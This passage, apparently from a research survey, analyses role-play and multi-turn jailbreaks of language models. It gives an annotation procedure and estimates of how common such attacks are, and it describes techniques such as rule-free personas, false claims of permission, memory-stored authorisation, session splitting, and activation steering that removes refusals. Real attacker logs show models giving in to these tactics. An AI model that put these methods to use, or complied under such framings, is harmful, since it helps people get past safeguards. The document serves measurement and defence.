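Chowdhury and colleagues also divided the templates into a persona with its assignment, a scenario, and closing instructions about the task and the form of the answer. Adding the instructions to a scenario raised harmful compliance by 53.7 points on average, and adding a scenario to the instructions raised it by 38.4. Adding the persona to both raised it by only 12.4, which suggests that the character can be the least important part of a role-play attack. This does not contradict the earlier study, which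 found a larger effect from an openly amoral character, because these templates used professional settings such as military intelligence and historical analysis.

Other researchers treat the model's usual helpful manner as a character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped 275 roles in the internal states of three open models. The roles differed mainly in how far they were from the default assistant. Pushing a model's states away from that default made it more willing to take on a role completely. Keeping the states within a fixed range made its behaviour more stable, including under persona-based jailbreaks.

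Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, pushed two small models towards a compliant persona. In one, the refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. Removing the persona direction at a late layer restored the rate to 96.8%, while removing a random direction left it at 1.6%. But 56.2% of that model's outputs after the push were degenerate, a category that includes incoherent text. The experiment also changed the model's internals without using role-play prompts. The compliant direction was nearly at right angles to the default-assistant direction, so the push may weaken refusals in a different way from the one Lu and colleagues found.

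*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), which covers several model designs, reports that suppressing the persona was less effective against actual role-play prompts and barely helped on its own. Strengthening refusal helped more, and doing both worked best.

Nobody yet knows whether any role would weaken refusals or only roles with certain traits. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a study of psychology experiments run on models, found that both personas tested sharply reduced refusal in one task. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require testing a persona with no traits, such as a bare name, which the study did not do.

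### A decision procedure for annotators

Annotators can apply these distinctions by answering the four questions below in order. The questions are a proposal, so a team should measure how well its own annotators agree before relying on them.

1. **Does the user give the model a role or a pretended setting?** A request to write in a certain voice counts as a role at this stage. If there is neither, skip to question 3.

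2. **Does the role carry the forbidden request, or is it decoration?** Cross out the words that set up the role and read what remains. The role carries the request if the character is supposed to supply the forbidden content, or if the character's freedom from rules is the reason for supplying it. It is decoration if it only changes the tone and the remaining text is a complete attack by another technique. This test concerns what the words are for. It cannot measure their effect, which Chowdhury and colleagues found to depend on the rest of the prompt.

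3. **Is there a claim about the user or about the model?** A user may claim to be someone else or to have permission. Alternatively, the user may claim that the model has no restrictions or is in a special mode. Record these separately. An outsider can sometimes check a claim about the user, for example against account records, while the provider already knows which modes its model has.

4. **Would the output be harmful outside the fiction?** Ask this first about what the user wants, which decides whether the message is an attack, and then about the reply, which decides whether there was a violation. For instructions, the test is whether a reader could lift them out of the story and use them. For content such as hate speech, the words themselves may break the rules whoever speaks them.

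Published studies define a successful attack differently. Shen and colleagues required the reply to answer the forbidden question, so a general description without the requested steps did not count. *Don't Listen To Me* graded replies as detailed, general, non-informative or a refusal, but counted everything except a refusal in its success rate. A story that mentions a crime but explains nothing could therefore count as a success under the second rule but not the first. A team that records each reply's grade can apply either rule later.

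Asking a model to play a villain is not evidence of an attack. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) reports that models play villains less convincingly than good characters, especially deceitful or manipulative villains, and attributes this to safety training. Writers therefore have an ordinary reason to press a model for a nastier character, and annotators who label that pressure as an attack will mislabel legitimate fiction.

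### Four cases

The table applies the questions to the secret-word game, in which the operator has forbidden the model to reveal a word.

| What the player does | Role | Claim | Harmful outside the fiction? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a story about a wizard who guards an invented word | Wizard, with no forbidden request to carry | None | No | Harmless fiction |
| Asks the model to answer as a different AI that has no rules, and to reveal the word | Carries the request | About the model | Yes | Role-play attack, alternate pattern |
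| Falsely says that they run the game and may see the word | None | About the user | Yes | False authorisation, outside a narrow count of role-play |
| Asks for the word in a simple code and wants the reply in pirate speech | Decoration | None | Yes | Encoding attack |

If the wizard in the first case speaks the real secret word, the model has broken the operator's rule, but this is a violation without a jailbreak because the player did nothing wrong. If the player asks the wizard to speak the real word, the request is a role-play attack, because the word is secret outside the story too.

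The false authorisation is harder to label. Giarrusso and colleagues list claims to an administrative role under privilege escalation, so that family fits best in their taxonomy. If the player had instead said that the word was for an authorised training exercise, the closest label would be benign context framing, which belongs to their impersonation family. Because a small change in the lie moves the attack into or out of the role-play count, the annotator should record the claim about the user in its own field. The annotator may be unable to tell from the text alone that the claim is false, and if it is true, there may be no attack. In that case, the annotator should record the claim as "unverified".

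### GPT-5 as an automatic labeller

All 91 attacks in the GPT-5 tests by Giarrusso and colleagues had succeeded. The set excluded attacks on the system's own restrictions, such as attempts to extract a hidden word, because judging malicious intent in those cases was subjective.

An attempt counted as detected if GPT-5 named a jailbreak technique instead of answering "benign". The table compares GPT-5's answers with and without the taxonomy.

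| | Detected with taxonomy | Missed with taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Detected without taxonomy | 58 | 2 |
| Missed without taxonomy | 13 | 18 |

Overall, detection rose from 65.9% to 78.0%. A split as uneven as 13 to 2 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the taxonomy made no difference. The gain was largest, at 29.4 points, for attacks meant to make the model state falsehoods, and minimal for those seeking information that could cause non-physical harm.

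GPT-5's average recall was low when it had to name the techniques, even when it was given the taxonomy. Supplying the taxonomy raised recall from 0.22 to 0.26 for the top-level families, from 0.14 to 0.20 for the second level, and from 0.17 to 0.23 for the third. These averages cover all techniques, so they do not measure how well GPT-5 recognises role-play in particular. Recall also does not penalise wrong labels, so a program that attached all seven families to every conversation would score a perfect 1 at the top level.

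The set contained no harmless conversations, so the tests did not measure false alarms, and a program that called every conversation a jailbreak would have detected 100% of the attacks. The taxonomy may have helped GPT-5 recognise attacks or just made it more likely to call any conversation a jailbreak, and it is unclear from the results which happened. Giarrusso and colleagues justify their focus on recall by arguing that blocking a harmless prompt is less serious than missing an attack. False alarms could still be a serious problem for role-play, since Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreak prompts were close in meaning to ordinary prompts that ask ChatGPT to play a character. A fair test of an automatic labeller would include many of those ordinary prompts.

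## Estimating the share of violations that involve role-play

Someone who says that most jailbreaks use role-play could mean any of four things:

- Share of circulating prompts: the fraction of jailbreak prompts on forums and websites that use role-play. Each prompt counts once, whether one person or a million people copy it.
- Share of attempts: the fraction of attacks sent to models that use role-play.
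- Success rate: the fraction of role-play attempts that end in a policy violation.
- Share of violations: the fraction of policy violations that followed a role-play attack.

A provider deciding how much effort to put into role-play defences mainly needs to know what share of violations involve role-play, but most of the evidence is about the other three quantities.

### From attempts to violations

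Suppose people make $N$ attempts, of which $V$ end in a violation. Role-play appears in $N_R$ of the attempts and $V_R$ of the violations. Its success rate is then $V_R/N_R$, the overall success rate is $V/N$, and

$$\frac{V_R}{V} = \frac{N_R}{N} \times \frac{V_R/N_R}{V/N}$$

Role-play's share of violations is its share of attempts times its success rate, divided by the overall success rate. This is true by definition for any set of counts, provided that all the counts use the same unit (messages, conversations or goals). If role-play makes up 20% of attempts and succeeds twice as often as the average attempt, it accounts for 40% of violations. If it succeeds as often as the average attempt, its share of violations equals its share of attempts.

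The answer also depends on whether $V$ includes violations that follow plain harmful requests. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent harmful prompts to eight open-weight models, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The models gave unsafe replies to 11.08% of the plain prompts and 18.65% of the rewritten ones. If these rates held in public use and one harmful request in ten used a jailbreak, then out of 1,000 harmful requests, the 100 jailbreaks would produce about 19 violations and the 900 plain requests about 100. Role-play could then account for at most 16% of all violations, even if every jailbreak used it.

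The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the benchmark's designers chose their prompts partly by how models had responded to them, so 16% is not an estimate for real traffic. But it shows that "share of violations" and "share of violations caused by jailbreaks" can be very different.

### The Sapienza challenge

The challenge that Giarrusso and colleagues ran at Sapienza University of Rome is useful here because the published results include all four counts. In two-hour sessions, 48 students on a Master's course attacked Minerva-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on Italian and English text. The organisers set nine tasks, such as eliciting bias, obtaining dangerous information and extracting a hidden word. The students produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded. Impersonation and fictional scenarios, the family that contains role-play, appeared in 696 conversations and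 105 successes, so

$$\frac{696}{1364} \times \frac{105/696}{185/1364} = 51.0\% \times \frac{15.1\%}{13.6\%} \approx 56.8\%$$

which is the same as $105/185$. The table gives the same quantities for every family.

| Family | Share of attempts | Success rate | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | 51.0% | 15.1% | 56.8% |
| Goal-conflicting attacks | 45.7% | 11.9% | 40.0% |
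| Cognitive overload | 21.2% | 13.1% | 20.5% |
| Persuasion | 18.3% | 14.4% | 19.5% |
| Data poisoning | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.4% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 10.2% | 9.4% | 7.0% |
| Privilege escalation | 7.3% | 11.0% | 5.9% |

Both columns of shares add up to about 168% because a conversation can have more than one label. Role-play was present in 56.8% of the successful conversations (105), but this does not show that it caused those successes, since another technique in the same conversation may have caused them. No single technique, used alone, produced more than 12 successes. If we count labels instead of conversations, the seven families appear 311 times among the successes, and impersonation accounts for 105 of those labels, or 34%.

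The success rates in the table are similar, so each family's share of successes is close to its share of attempts. Role-play was the most common family among the successes mainly because students used it so often. Role-play conversations succeeded 15.1% of the time, compared with 12.0% for the other 668. If conversations were independent and role-play made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 9% of the time. But the conversations were not independent, because each student contributed 28 conversations on average and the dataset counts branches of a conversation separately. The evidence that role-play worked better than the alternatives is therefore weak.

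A narrower definition would lower role-play's share. Benign context framing (a research setting, for example), which belongs to the impersonation family, appeared 291 times, 51 of them alone. Excluding conversations where this framing was the only sign of role-play would remove between 51 and 291 of the 696, leaving role-play with 30% to 47% of attempts. The family totals are not enough to calculate how many successes would also be removed.

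The share also depends on which successes are counted. Attacks on the system's own restrictions account for 94 of them, and the GPT-5 tests left these out and used the other 91. Such attacks break an operator's rule, but a moderator concerned with dangerous content would probably not count them. The family totals do not separate the two kinds of task, so role-play could have appeared in as few as 11 of the 91 successes or in all of them. One of the restriction tasks also had a success rate of 48%, which weights the totals toward whatever techniques students happened to use on it.

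### Why the students do not represent the public

The organisers told the students to attack the model and chose their goals, whereas members of the public choose their own, and many have no interest in the nine tasks. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least weekly. About a quarter said they had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused, often out of curiosity, for fun or to find information.

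Many of those people may only have reworded a question or asked again. The survey covered their motives but not their techniques, so it doesn't show what share of attempts used role-play. It also counted people rather than attempts, so someone who tried once counts the same as someone who tries every day. It does suggest that there are many casual users, whose habits may differ from those of students in an attack exercise.

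Role-play's share of violations also depends on the model. In the benchmark by Maple and colleagues, jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe replies by about 21 percentage points in the three smaller models (31 billion parameters or fewer), but by only 7.57 points on average across all eight. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies to jailbreaks than to plain requests, perhaps because they recognised the jailbreak format and refused. With only eight models, the link to size is tentative. Still, if a model recognises well-known role-play prompts, role-play's share of violations could be well below its share of attempts. Results from one 7-billion-parameter model cannot show whether this happens in the large commercial systems most people use.

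### High success rates

*Red Teaming the Mind of the Machine* (Pathade, 2025) reports that role-play prompts succeeded 89.6% of the time, the highest rate of four categories. Logic traps succeeded 81.4% of the time, encoding tricks 76.2% and multi-turn attacks 68.7%. The tests used more than 1,400 prompts on GPT-4, Claude 2, Mistral 7B and Vicuna-13B.

Role-play's share of successful jailbreaks also depends on how many prompts fell into each category, which the paper does not give. The 89.6% figure therefore does not show that role-play accounts for that share of successes, or even for most of them. The table applies Pathade's four success rates to three invented mixes of attempts, in which the categories other than role-play split the remaining attempts equally.

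| Role-play's share of attempts | Role-play's success rate | Role-play's share of successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89.6% | 12% |
| 25% | 89.6% | 28% |
| 70% | 89.6% | 73% |

Role-play's share of successes is close to its share of attempts, and would be about the same if its success rate were a few points lower. Most techniques work most of the time, so knowing which one works best adds little to the estimate.

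The figures themselves are also doubtful. Pathade reports success rates of 85.5% for political content, 79.4% for legal content and 76.1% for sexually explicit content. These are identical to the averages that Shen and colleagues had reported for political lobbying, legal opinion and pornography. Those averages came from six models, only some of which Pathade tested. Independent experiments on different sets of models would be very unlikely to produce three exact matches, and the paper does not explain them. The 89.6% figure is therefore best treated as unverified.

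The benchmark by Maple and colleagues is a better source for the general finding that role-play works well. Role-play attacks, template attacks, and attacks that wrap a request in a structured format were among the most successful in it. Maple and colleagues chose attacks to cover the categories of a taxonomy, not to match how often people use them, so the results can't show role-play's share of attempts either. They also excluded an attack based on content framing and deception from the results because the automatic judges could not assess it properly.

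### Prompts that people shared

The best-known evidence that role-play dominates comes from collections of shared prompts. For example, 97% of the 78 prompts collected by Liu and colleagues involved pretending. Shen and colleagues found 1,405 jailbreaks among 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, websites and open datasets. They describe role-play as a common strategy but do not report its overall share.

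Collections like these record which prompts people posted, but not how often anyone used them. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks in the larger collection, 79% did so only once, and many of those prompts may have had few users besides their authors. In tests of 55 prompts on GPT-3.5, the average success rate was 68.5%, but 15 of the prompts exceeded 95%. If users mostly chose the prompts that worked, a few prompts could have caused most of the violations, regardless of what else was in the collection.

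Collections also miss prompts that people keep private. Shen and colleagues found Discord users who, to avoid detection, asked others not to post their prompts publicly. One group of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit.

The researchers' search method may have slightly favoured role-play. On two Reddit forums, they treated posts tagged "Jailbreak" or "Bypass & Personas" as likely jailbreaks, which gave persona-based prompts an extra chance of being collected. But those forums supplied only 200 of the 1,405 prompts, so this cannot have changed the whole collection much.

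All these prompts are at least two and a half years old, and most were written for models that providers have since replaced. They are good evidence that role-play was central to early jailbreaking, but they provide little evidence about its share today.

### Public chat logs

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) comes closer to real attempts because it starts from conversations between ordinary users and chatbots. The researchers searched two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, for single-turn conversations in which OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged the prompt or the reply. They then sent each prompt to a model with light safety training and kept the roughly 16,850 that drew a harmful answer.

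GPT-4 found 105,438 jailbreak tactics in these prompts, more than six per prompt. Grouping similar descriptions reduced them to 5,688 distinct tactics. "Role play" and "fictional character" were among the most common themes in the descriptions. This supports the view that ordinary users relied on role-play, as did people who post on jailbreak forums.

The researchers measured themes with a word cloud, which shows how often words occur in the descriptions of tactics. It does not show the share of prompts that involve role-play, because a prompt with three role-play tactics could be counted three times. The frequency of any single tactic would not help much either, because the initial list of 35 has separate entries for playing an evil chatbot, playing a sexual character, giving the model a personality and contrasting a good bot with a bad one. A broad count of role-play would combine these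 entries.

The filtering makes the sample hard to interpret as either attempts or violations. Because the test used a different model from the one in the original conversation, it kept some prompts that the original chatbot had refused and may have dropped others that had worked. It could also keep plain harmful requests if the weakly trained model answered them, and one of the 35 listed tactics is just asking politely.

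### Logs from criminals' machines

The most recent evidence about real attackers comes from *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 study by Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group. The researchers examined prompt logs from people who used AI tools to write malicious software, run fraud or search for security holes. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the attackers had exposed these logs online by mistake, and the tools included Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.

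The logs contained no sophisticated encoding. One of the most common ways past a refusal was simply to claim permission, for example by saying that the user owned the target system. Many attackers said they were taking part in a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays people to report flaws. Others split a risky job across several sessions and files. Some gave the model a persona or wrote blanket authorisation into its stored memory, and Cisco Talos reports some success with these methods too.

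This is the best available evidence against assuming that role-play still dominates. Attackers who want working software may not need an elaborate character when a short lie is enough. But Cisco Talos does not give the number of logs or a count for any technique, so we cannot turn "common" into a percentage. The sample over-represents careless attackers, and it covers hacking and fraud, not the sexual content or hate speech that other users seek. Some of the people in the logs may also have been legitimate security testers whose claims were true, so the model's help to them may not have broken any rule.

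The amount of role-play counted in the logs also depends on the definition. A newsletter from the same group, Cisco Talos' *Why metaphor may dictate your security strategy*, calls the bug-bounty claims "personas", although the user is describing their own work and the model plays no character. The table applies three definitions to four cases from the study. The narrow definition requires a character or a fictional setting. The broad definition, which resembles the Sapienza family, adds respectable settings such as research or a competition. The broadest adds any doubtful claim users make about themselves.

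| Case | Narrow | Broad | Broadest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker configures the model as a criminal hacker called "Alex" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The attacker says that attacks on live camera sites are part of a hacking competition | No | Yes | Yes |
| The sender of bulk email claims that the recipients are his own former users | No | No | Yes |
| The attackers split an intrusion into small tasks described in neutral words | No | No | No |

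Role-play appears in one, two or three of the four cases, depending on the definition, so changing the definition can triple the count. The cases are illustrations, not a random sample, so these proportions don't measure how common each type is.

An automatic labeller could also mistake the intrusion in the last row for role-play, because its operators gave more than a dozen AI agents titles such as "scout" and "hunter". These titles described each agent's job, and the technique was to keep each agent's task too small to look harmful.

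Counting attempts is also difficult because the result depends on the unit. One operator in the study ran two very long sessions in which the model took more than 4,200 actions in total. Another ran 64 sessions with more than 500 actions in total. Counting by session gives the second operator 32 times the weight of the first, while counting by action gives the first about eight times the weight of the second. If the attackers prefer different techniques, the choice of unit alone could reverse which technique appears more common.

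### What a provider can and cannot see

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft see far more traffic than an outside researcher, so their misuse reports could in principle supply a better estimate. A usable report would include the number of violations examined, how the provider found them, how many involved role-play, and the definition of role-play used. Descriptions of individual cases cannot replace these numbers. For example, in a post about threats involving its Gemini models, Google says that attackers often ask the model to act as a cybersecurity expert, and describes a group that did so while looking for flaws in router software. The post doesn't give the total number of cases, so "often" can't be converted into a share. People also use expert personas simply to get better technical answers, so finding one in a violation does not prove that it weakened a refusal.

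Even a complete count from a provider would miss the violations that nobody detected. This matters if monitoring finds some kinds more easily than others. Let $r_R$ be the fraction of role-play violations that a provider finds and $r_O$ the fraction of other violations. Then

$$\frac{\text{role-play found}}{\text{others found}} = \frac{\text{role-play violations}}{\text{other violations}} \times \frac{r_R}{r_O}$$

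Suppose 50 violations involve role-play and 50 do not, so the true role-play share is 50%. A provider that finds 45 of the role-play cases and 15 of the others will report a share of 75%. If it instead finds 15 of the role-play cases and 45 of the others, it will report 25%.

Nobody knows which error is more likely. Famous role-play prompts are easier to find because their wording is recognisable, but new ones can look like the ordinary character games that many people play with chatbots. A false claim of permission may leave no sign, since a provider often cannot tell whether the user owns the system. Research samples have the same problem. The prompts in *WildTeaming at Scale* came only from conversations that a moderation filter had flagged. In 2023, Shen and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation filter lowered the success rate of shared jailbreaks by only 9.1 percentage points, so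 a sample that depends on this kind of filter could miss many successful attacks.

Providers also see only their own traffic. The attacker who created "Alex" met resistance from a mainstream model, then moved to an uncensored one that complied. The mainstream provider's records would show a role-play attempt that largely failed, and none of the later harm. If many attackers did the same, a provider's figures would understate how effective role-play was across all the models that attackers used.

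A violation can also occur in a later session than the technique that made it possible. One fraudster in the Cisco Talos logs stored in the model's memory a claim that all of his targets were approved, and the claim then applied to every later session. Someone who labelled only the messages from a later session would see a plain request and a compliant reply.

### The range that the evidence allows

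The Sapienza challenge provides the only measured share, 56.8%. The 95% confidence interval would be about 50% to 64% if its conversations were independent. They are not, so the real uncertainty is larger, even for similar students attacking the same model.

For public use today, the range is much wider. A low estimate might use the narrow definition and assume attackers like those in the Cisco Talos logs. If role-play appeared in 5% of their attempts and worked as well as the average technique, it would account for 5% of the violations that jailbreaks cause. A high estimate might use the broad definition and assume that role-play is still almost as popular as in the early prompt collections. If it appeared in 70% of attempts and succeeded at 1.11 times the average rate, as in the Sapienza challenge, it would account for about 78% of those violations.

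The evidence therefore allows a share anywhere from roughly 5% to 80%. Both ends of this range depend on assumed shares of attempts that no study has measured, and both would be lower if violations from plain harmful requests were included. It is reasonable to call role-play a common and often effective technique, but nobody has shown that it causes most violations in public use, or that it has become rare. A provider could estimate the share for its own service much more precisely by labelling a random sample of 400 confirmed violations. This would give the share of its detected violations that involve role-play to within about five percentage points, under whichever definition it chose.

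## Telling single-turn from multi-turn attacks and measuring the difference

A long conversation can contain a single-turn attack. If a player of the secret-word game makes small talk for nine messages and then sends a complete role-play attack in the tenth, an input filter needs only the tenth message to detect it. Classifying attacks by the number of messages would wrongly label this one as multi-turn.

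A better test is how much of the conversation someone must read to see both the harmful purpose and the technique for getting it past the model. The attack is single-turn if one user message shows both, and multi-turn if the reader needs several messages.

### Repeats, early personas and invented conversations

Someone who sends the same forbidden request nine times, perhaps rewording it after each refusal, has made nine attempts at a single-turn attack. Each message contains the full request, so an input filter has nine chances to catch it. The attack becomes multi-turn once a message depends on an earlier one for its meaning, for instance by asking the model to continue from a partial answer.

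An attack is harder to label when the attacker sets up a persona early and uses it later. Suppose a player tells the model in the first message to be an AI with no rules, then asks it for the secret word in the fifth. The fifth message reveals the purpose, so an input filter has a fair chance of stopping it. But the attack is multi-turn, because the fifth message on its own is a plain harmful request and the role-play that might persuade the model is in the first. Annotators should also record that one message revealed the purpose. Otherwise, if an input filter misses that message, the team may wrongly treat the miss as unavoidable.

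Some attackers write an invented conversation, including replies the model never gave, and send it as one message. This is a single-turn attack no matter how many turns it imitates, because the filter receives all of it at once.

| What the player does | Is the purpose visible in one message? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the same role-play attack nine times | Yes, in each | Single-turn, nine attempts |
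| Sets up a rule-free AI in turn 1 and asks it for the word in turn 5 | Yes, in turn 5, but the role-play is elsewhere | Multi-turn |
| Sends one message with an invented chat in which the model has already agreed to reveal the word | Yes | Single-turn |
| Asks twelve yes-or-no questions that together identify the word | No | Multi-turn |
| Asks six of those questions in one conversation and six in another | No | Multi-turn, across conversations |

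In the last case, even a detector that reads a whole conversation falls short. Six answers still leave 64 of the 4,096 candidate words.

### A formal model of the attack

*SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of multi-turn attacks. It describes 45 attack methods as variations on one loop, based on a literature search that ran until 10 August 2026.

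In the simplest version, the attacker has a harmful goal $G$ and a budget of $N$ turns in one conversation. $H_{t-1}$ is the history before turn $t$. The attacker first chooses or revises a strategy $\sigma_t$, then writes a message $q_t$, and the model $M$ gives a reply $r_t$:

$$\sigma_t \sim \mu(\cdot \mid \sigma_{t-1}, H_{t-1}), \qquad q_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid G, H_{t-1}, \sigma_t), \qquad r_t \sim M(\cdot \mid q_t, H_{t-1})$$

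The symbol $\sim$ means that each item is a random draw that depends on the terms after the bar. The attacker uses $\mu$ to update the strategy and $\pi$ to write messages. The new message and reply are then added to the history. In the general version, the attacker runs several conversations at once and applies lessons from one to another.

After each turn, a judge $J$ scores an output $O_t$ against the goal. This output is usually the latest reply, but it can be an answer that the attacker has pieced together from several replies. The attack succeeds if

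$$J(O_t, G) \geq \tau \quad \text{for some turn } t \leq N$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. In their own experiments, the judge was GPT-4o, which scored replies from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as success.

The attacker and the judge both use the goal $G$, but neither the model nor a filter receives it directly. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues therefore separate the judge, which measures success in an experiment, from the monitor, which has to protect a real system without knowing the goal. Like the monitor, someone labelling logs has to work without knowing $G$.

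The success rule also gives a long conversation more chances to produce a false success. If a judge wrongly counts 2% of harmless replies as violations and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error over ten turns is about 18%, compared with 2% for a test that judges one reply per goal.

### Four ways to organise a harmful purpose

The same researchers sort attacks by where the attacker organises the harmful purpose:

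- Dialogue escalation works through the content of the messages. Earlier, harmless-looking turns make a later request seem reasonable, or the attacker divides the goal into questions that look harmless one by one.
- Strategy refinement works through the plan. The goal usually stays fixed while the attacker follows a prepared schedule, searches for a better approach using scores, or has a language model revise the plan after each reply.
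- Trajectory branching explores several related conversations and uses what happens in one to guide the others.
- Session splitting divides the goal among separate sessions, each with a harmless-looking part, and combines the answers outside all of them.

An attack can belong to more than one class. Two reviewers labeled the 45 methods independently and agreed on 40, which is better evidence of reliability than most of the general taxonomies offer. The classes don't describe how an attack persuades the model, so an attack that builds a character over several turns still needs a separate role-play label.

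The scheme is mainly useful to defenders for showing how much a monitor has to read. Detecting escalation and refinement usually requires the whole conversation, while detecting branching and splitting requires a way to link conversations. The survey found only eight methods that branch and three that split, and the researchers found no implementations of either that suited their controlled experiments. Cisco Talos found real attackers dividing jobs across sessions, so the shortage of studies may reflect what is easy to test more than what attackers do.

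The survey included only attacks that used at least two attacker messages with replies, or several coordinated conversations. This test is looser than one based on where a reader can see the attack's purpose. The survey's table shows that six of the 45 methods reveal their intent in a single turn, so a good input filter might stop some attacks that researchers call multi-turn.

### Human attackers against automated ones

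The best-known early evidence that the number of turns matters comes from *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). Expert attackers from Scale AI used an ordinary chat interface against four defences and exceeded a 70% success rate on 240 harmful goals from HarmBench, a public set. Reported success rates for automated single-turn attacks on the same defences were in the single digits. The published collection of successful attacks contains 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations, or about 5.4 prompts each.

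This showed that the defences were much weaker than one would expect from their published scores. It did not show how much of the difference came from using multiple turns, because the study changed the attacker and the format together. It compared a set of six automated programs with human specialists, who could read each reply and think about it. The specialists might have done nearly as well by sending improved single messages in fresh chats. The 2026 survey classes their method partly as branching, meaning they explored more than one route to a goal, so extra tries may also have contributed to the difference.

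*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) uses an automated attacker instead of human ones. It compares a small Llama model with a version hardened by "circuit breakers", a form of training that disrupts the internal states leading to harmful answers. The attacker ran 20 gradually escalating conversations for each of ten goals against both models. The attacks succeeded only slightly less often against the hardened model. In earlier work, circuit breakers had reduced the average success rate of various single-turn attacks to 3.8%.

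The protection apparently did not carry over well to gradual escalation. But the 3.8% comes from a different study with other attacks, and the researchers found that the automatic scorer's results did not always match their definition of success. They checked five attacks by hand, which confirms that such attacks exist but does little to make the rates more precise.

### Cisco's tests of 23 models

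Cisco has published the largest sets of paired single-turn and multi-turn results. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) sent 1,024 single prompts to each of eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For the multi-turn stage, a language model acted as the attacker in nearly 500 conversations, according to Help Net Security's *How attackers use patience to push past AI guardrails*. Another language model judged the replies.

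Single-turn attacks succeeded between 6.35% and 21.97% of the time, and multi-turn attacks between 25.86% (against Google's Gemma-3-1B) and 92.78% (against Mistral Large-2). The report describes the increase as twofold to tenfold, but in its table the multi-turn rate ranges from 1.7 times the single-turn rate for Gemma to 8.5 times for Microsoft's Phi-4.

Role-play succeeded about as often as other multi-turn strategies. Averaged over the eight models, it worked about 62% of the time, compared with 64% to 66% for gradual escalation, misdirection, splitting up information and reframing a refused request. Success rates varied far more by model than by strategy, with role-play succeeding 92% of the time against Mistral Large-2 and 20% against Gemma.

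*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) extended the comparison to 15 closed models, with 2,006 single prompts for each and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% in the single-turn tests and from 7.89% to 88.30% in the multi-turn tests. The change between formats varied widely by model. The success rate rose from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4, and from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so these rates are already out of date.

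All three Amazon Nova models, by contrast, had lower rates in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test. Nova Lite's rate was 34.74 percentage points lower. Nova 2 Lite's rate fell from 34.05% to 7.89%, as the news site DIGIT reported, and was the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models.

An attacker with several turns can always begin with the best single prompt, so a capable multi-turn attacker should do at least as well as a single-turn one when the goals and judge are the same. The reversals in the Nova results therefore suggest that the two tests differed in their goals, their prompts or the skill of the attacker. If so, these differences could also have inflated the gaps for other models.

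Changing one setting also had a large effect. When Conley and Chang switched on reasoning mode in Grok 4.1 Fast, which makes the model work through a problem before replying, its multi-turn rate fell by 44.83 points. The evaluation was otherwise identical, so this comparison is cleaner than those between companies. But it involves only one model and does not show that reasoning helps in general.

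The success rate is a share of the 6,986 attacks, which took place in 1,456 conversations, or about 4.8 attacks per conversation. The share of conversations with at least one successful attack could be higher. Attacks in the same conversation are also unlikely to be independent, so the effective sample size is probably smaller than 6,986. There were only about 97 conversations per model on average.

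Cisco has a commercial interest in these results because it sells AI security products, and the 2025 tests ran on one of them. In that report's disclaimer, Cisco says the findings are meant to highlight risks and "the value of professional AI security solutions". Large failures in unprotected models help make that case. But Cisco also published the Nova results, which complicate the claim that conversation makes every model weaker. Cisco states in the 2026 report that it tested base models, not products with their own filters, so the report's rates do not measure how often an attack would succeed against a deployed chatbot.

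### Is it just more tries?

A ten-turn conversation gives an attacker ten replies, and so ten chances to succeed, while a single prompt gives one. Yang and colleagues made this point in *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025). Corll's *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) summarises their result as showing that multi-turn jailbreaks are roughly equivalent to resampling single-turn attacks, that is, trying them repeatedly.

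The earlier formula for repeated attempts shows why this could matter. At 3% per independent try, the chance of at least one success in nine is

$$1 - 0.97^9 \approx 24\%$$

An eightfold increase can occur even if a model has no special weakness to conversation. The table applies the same formula to some of Cisco's results. Its last column shows roughly how many independent tries at the single-turn rate would produce the multi-turn rate.

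| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Independent tries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 15.33% | 25.86% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 10 |
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 15 |

Someone who opened a new chat and tried again only five to fifteen times might match most of the multi-turn rates, if the tries were independent.

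They may be far from independent. Suppose a model always answers 3 of 100 forbidden requests and never answers the other 97. The average success rate is 3%, and it stays at 3% after nine tries or nine hundred. Real goals also differ in difficulty, so the formula will usually exaggerate what repetition achieves. Corll attributes to Yang and colleagues a curve that allows for this:

$$S(k) = A - B e^{-ck}$$

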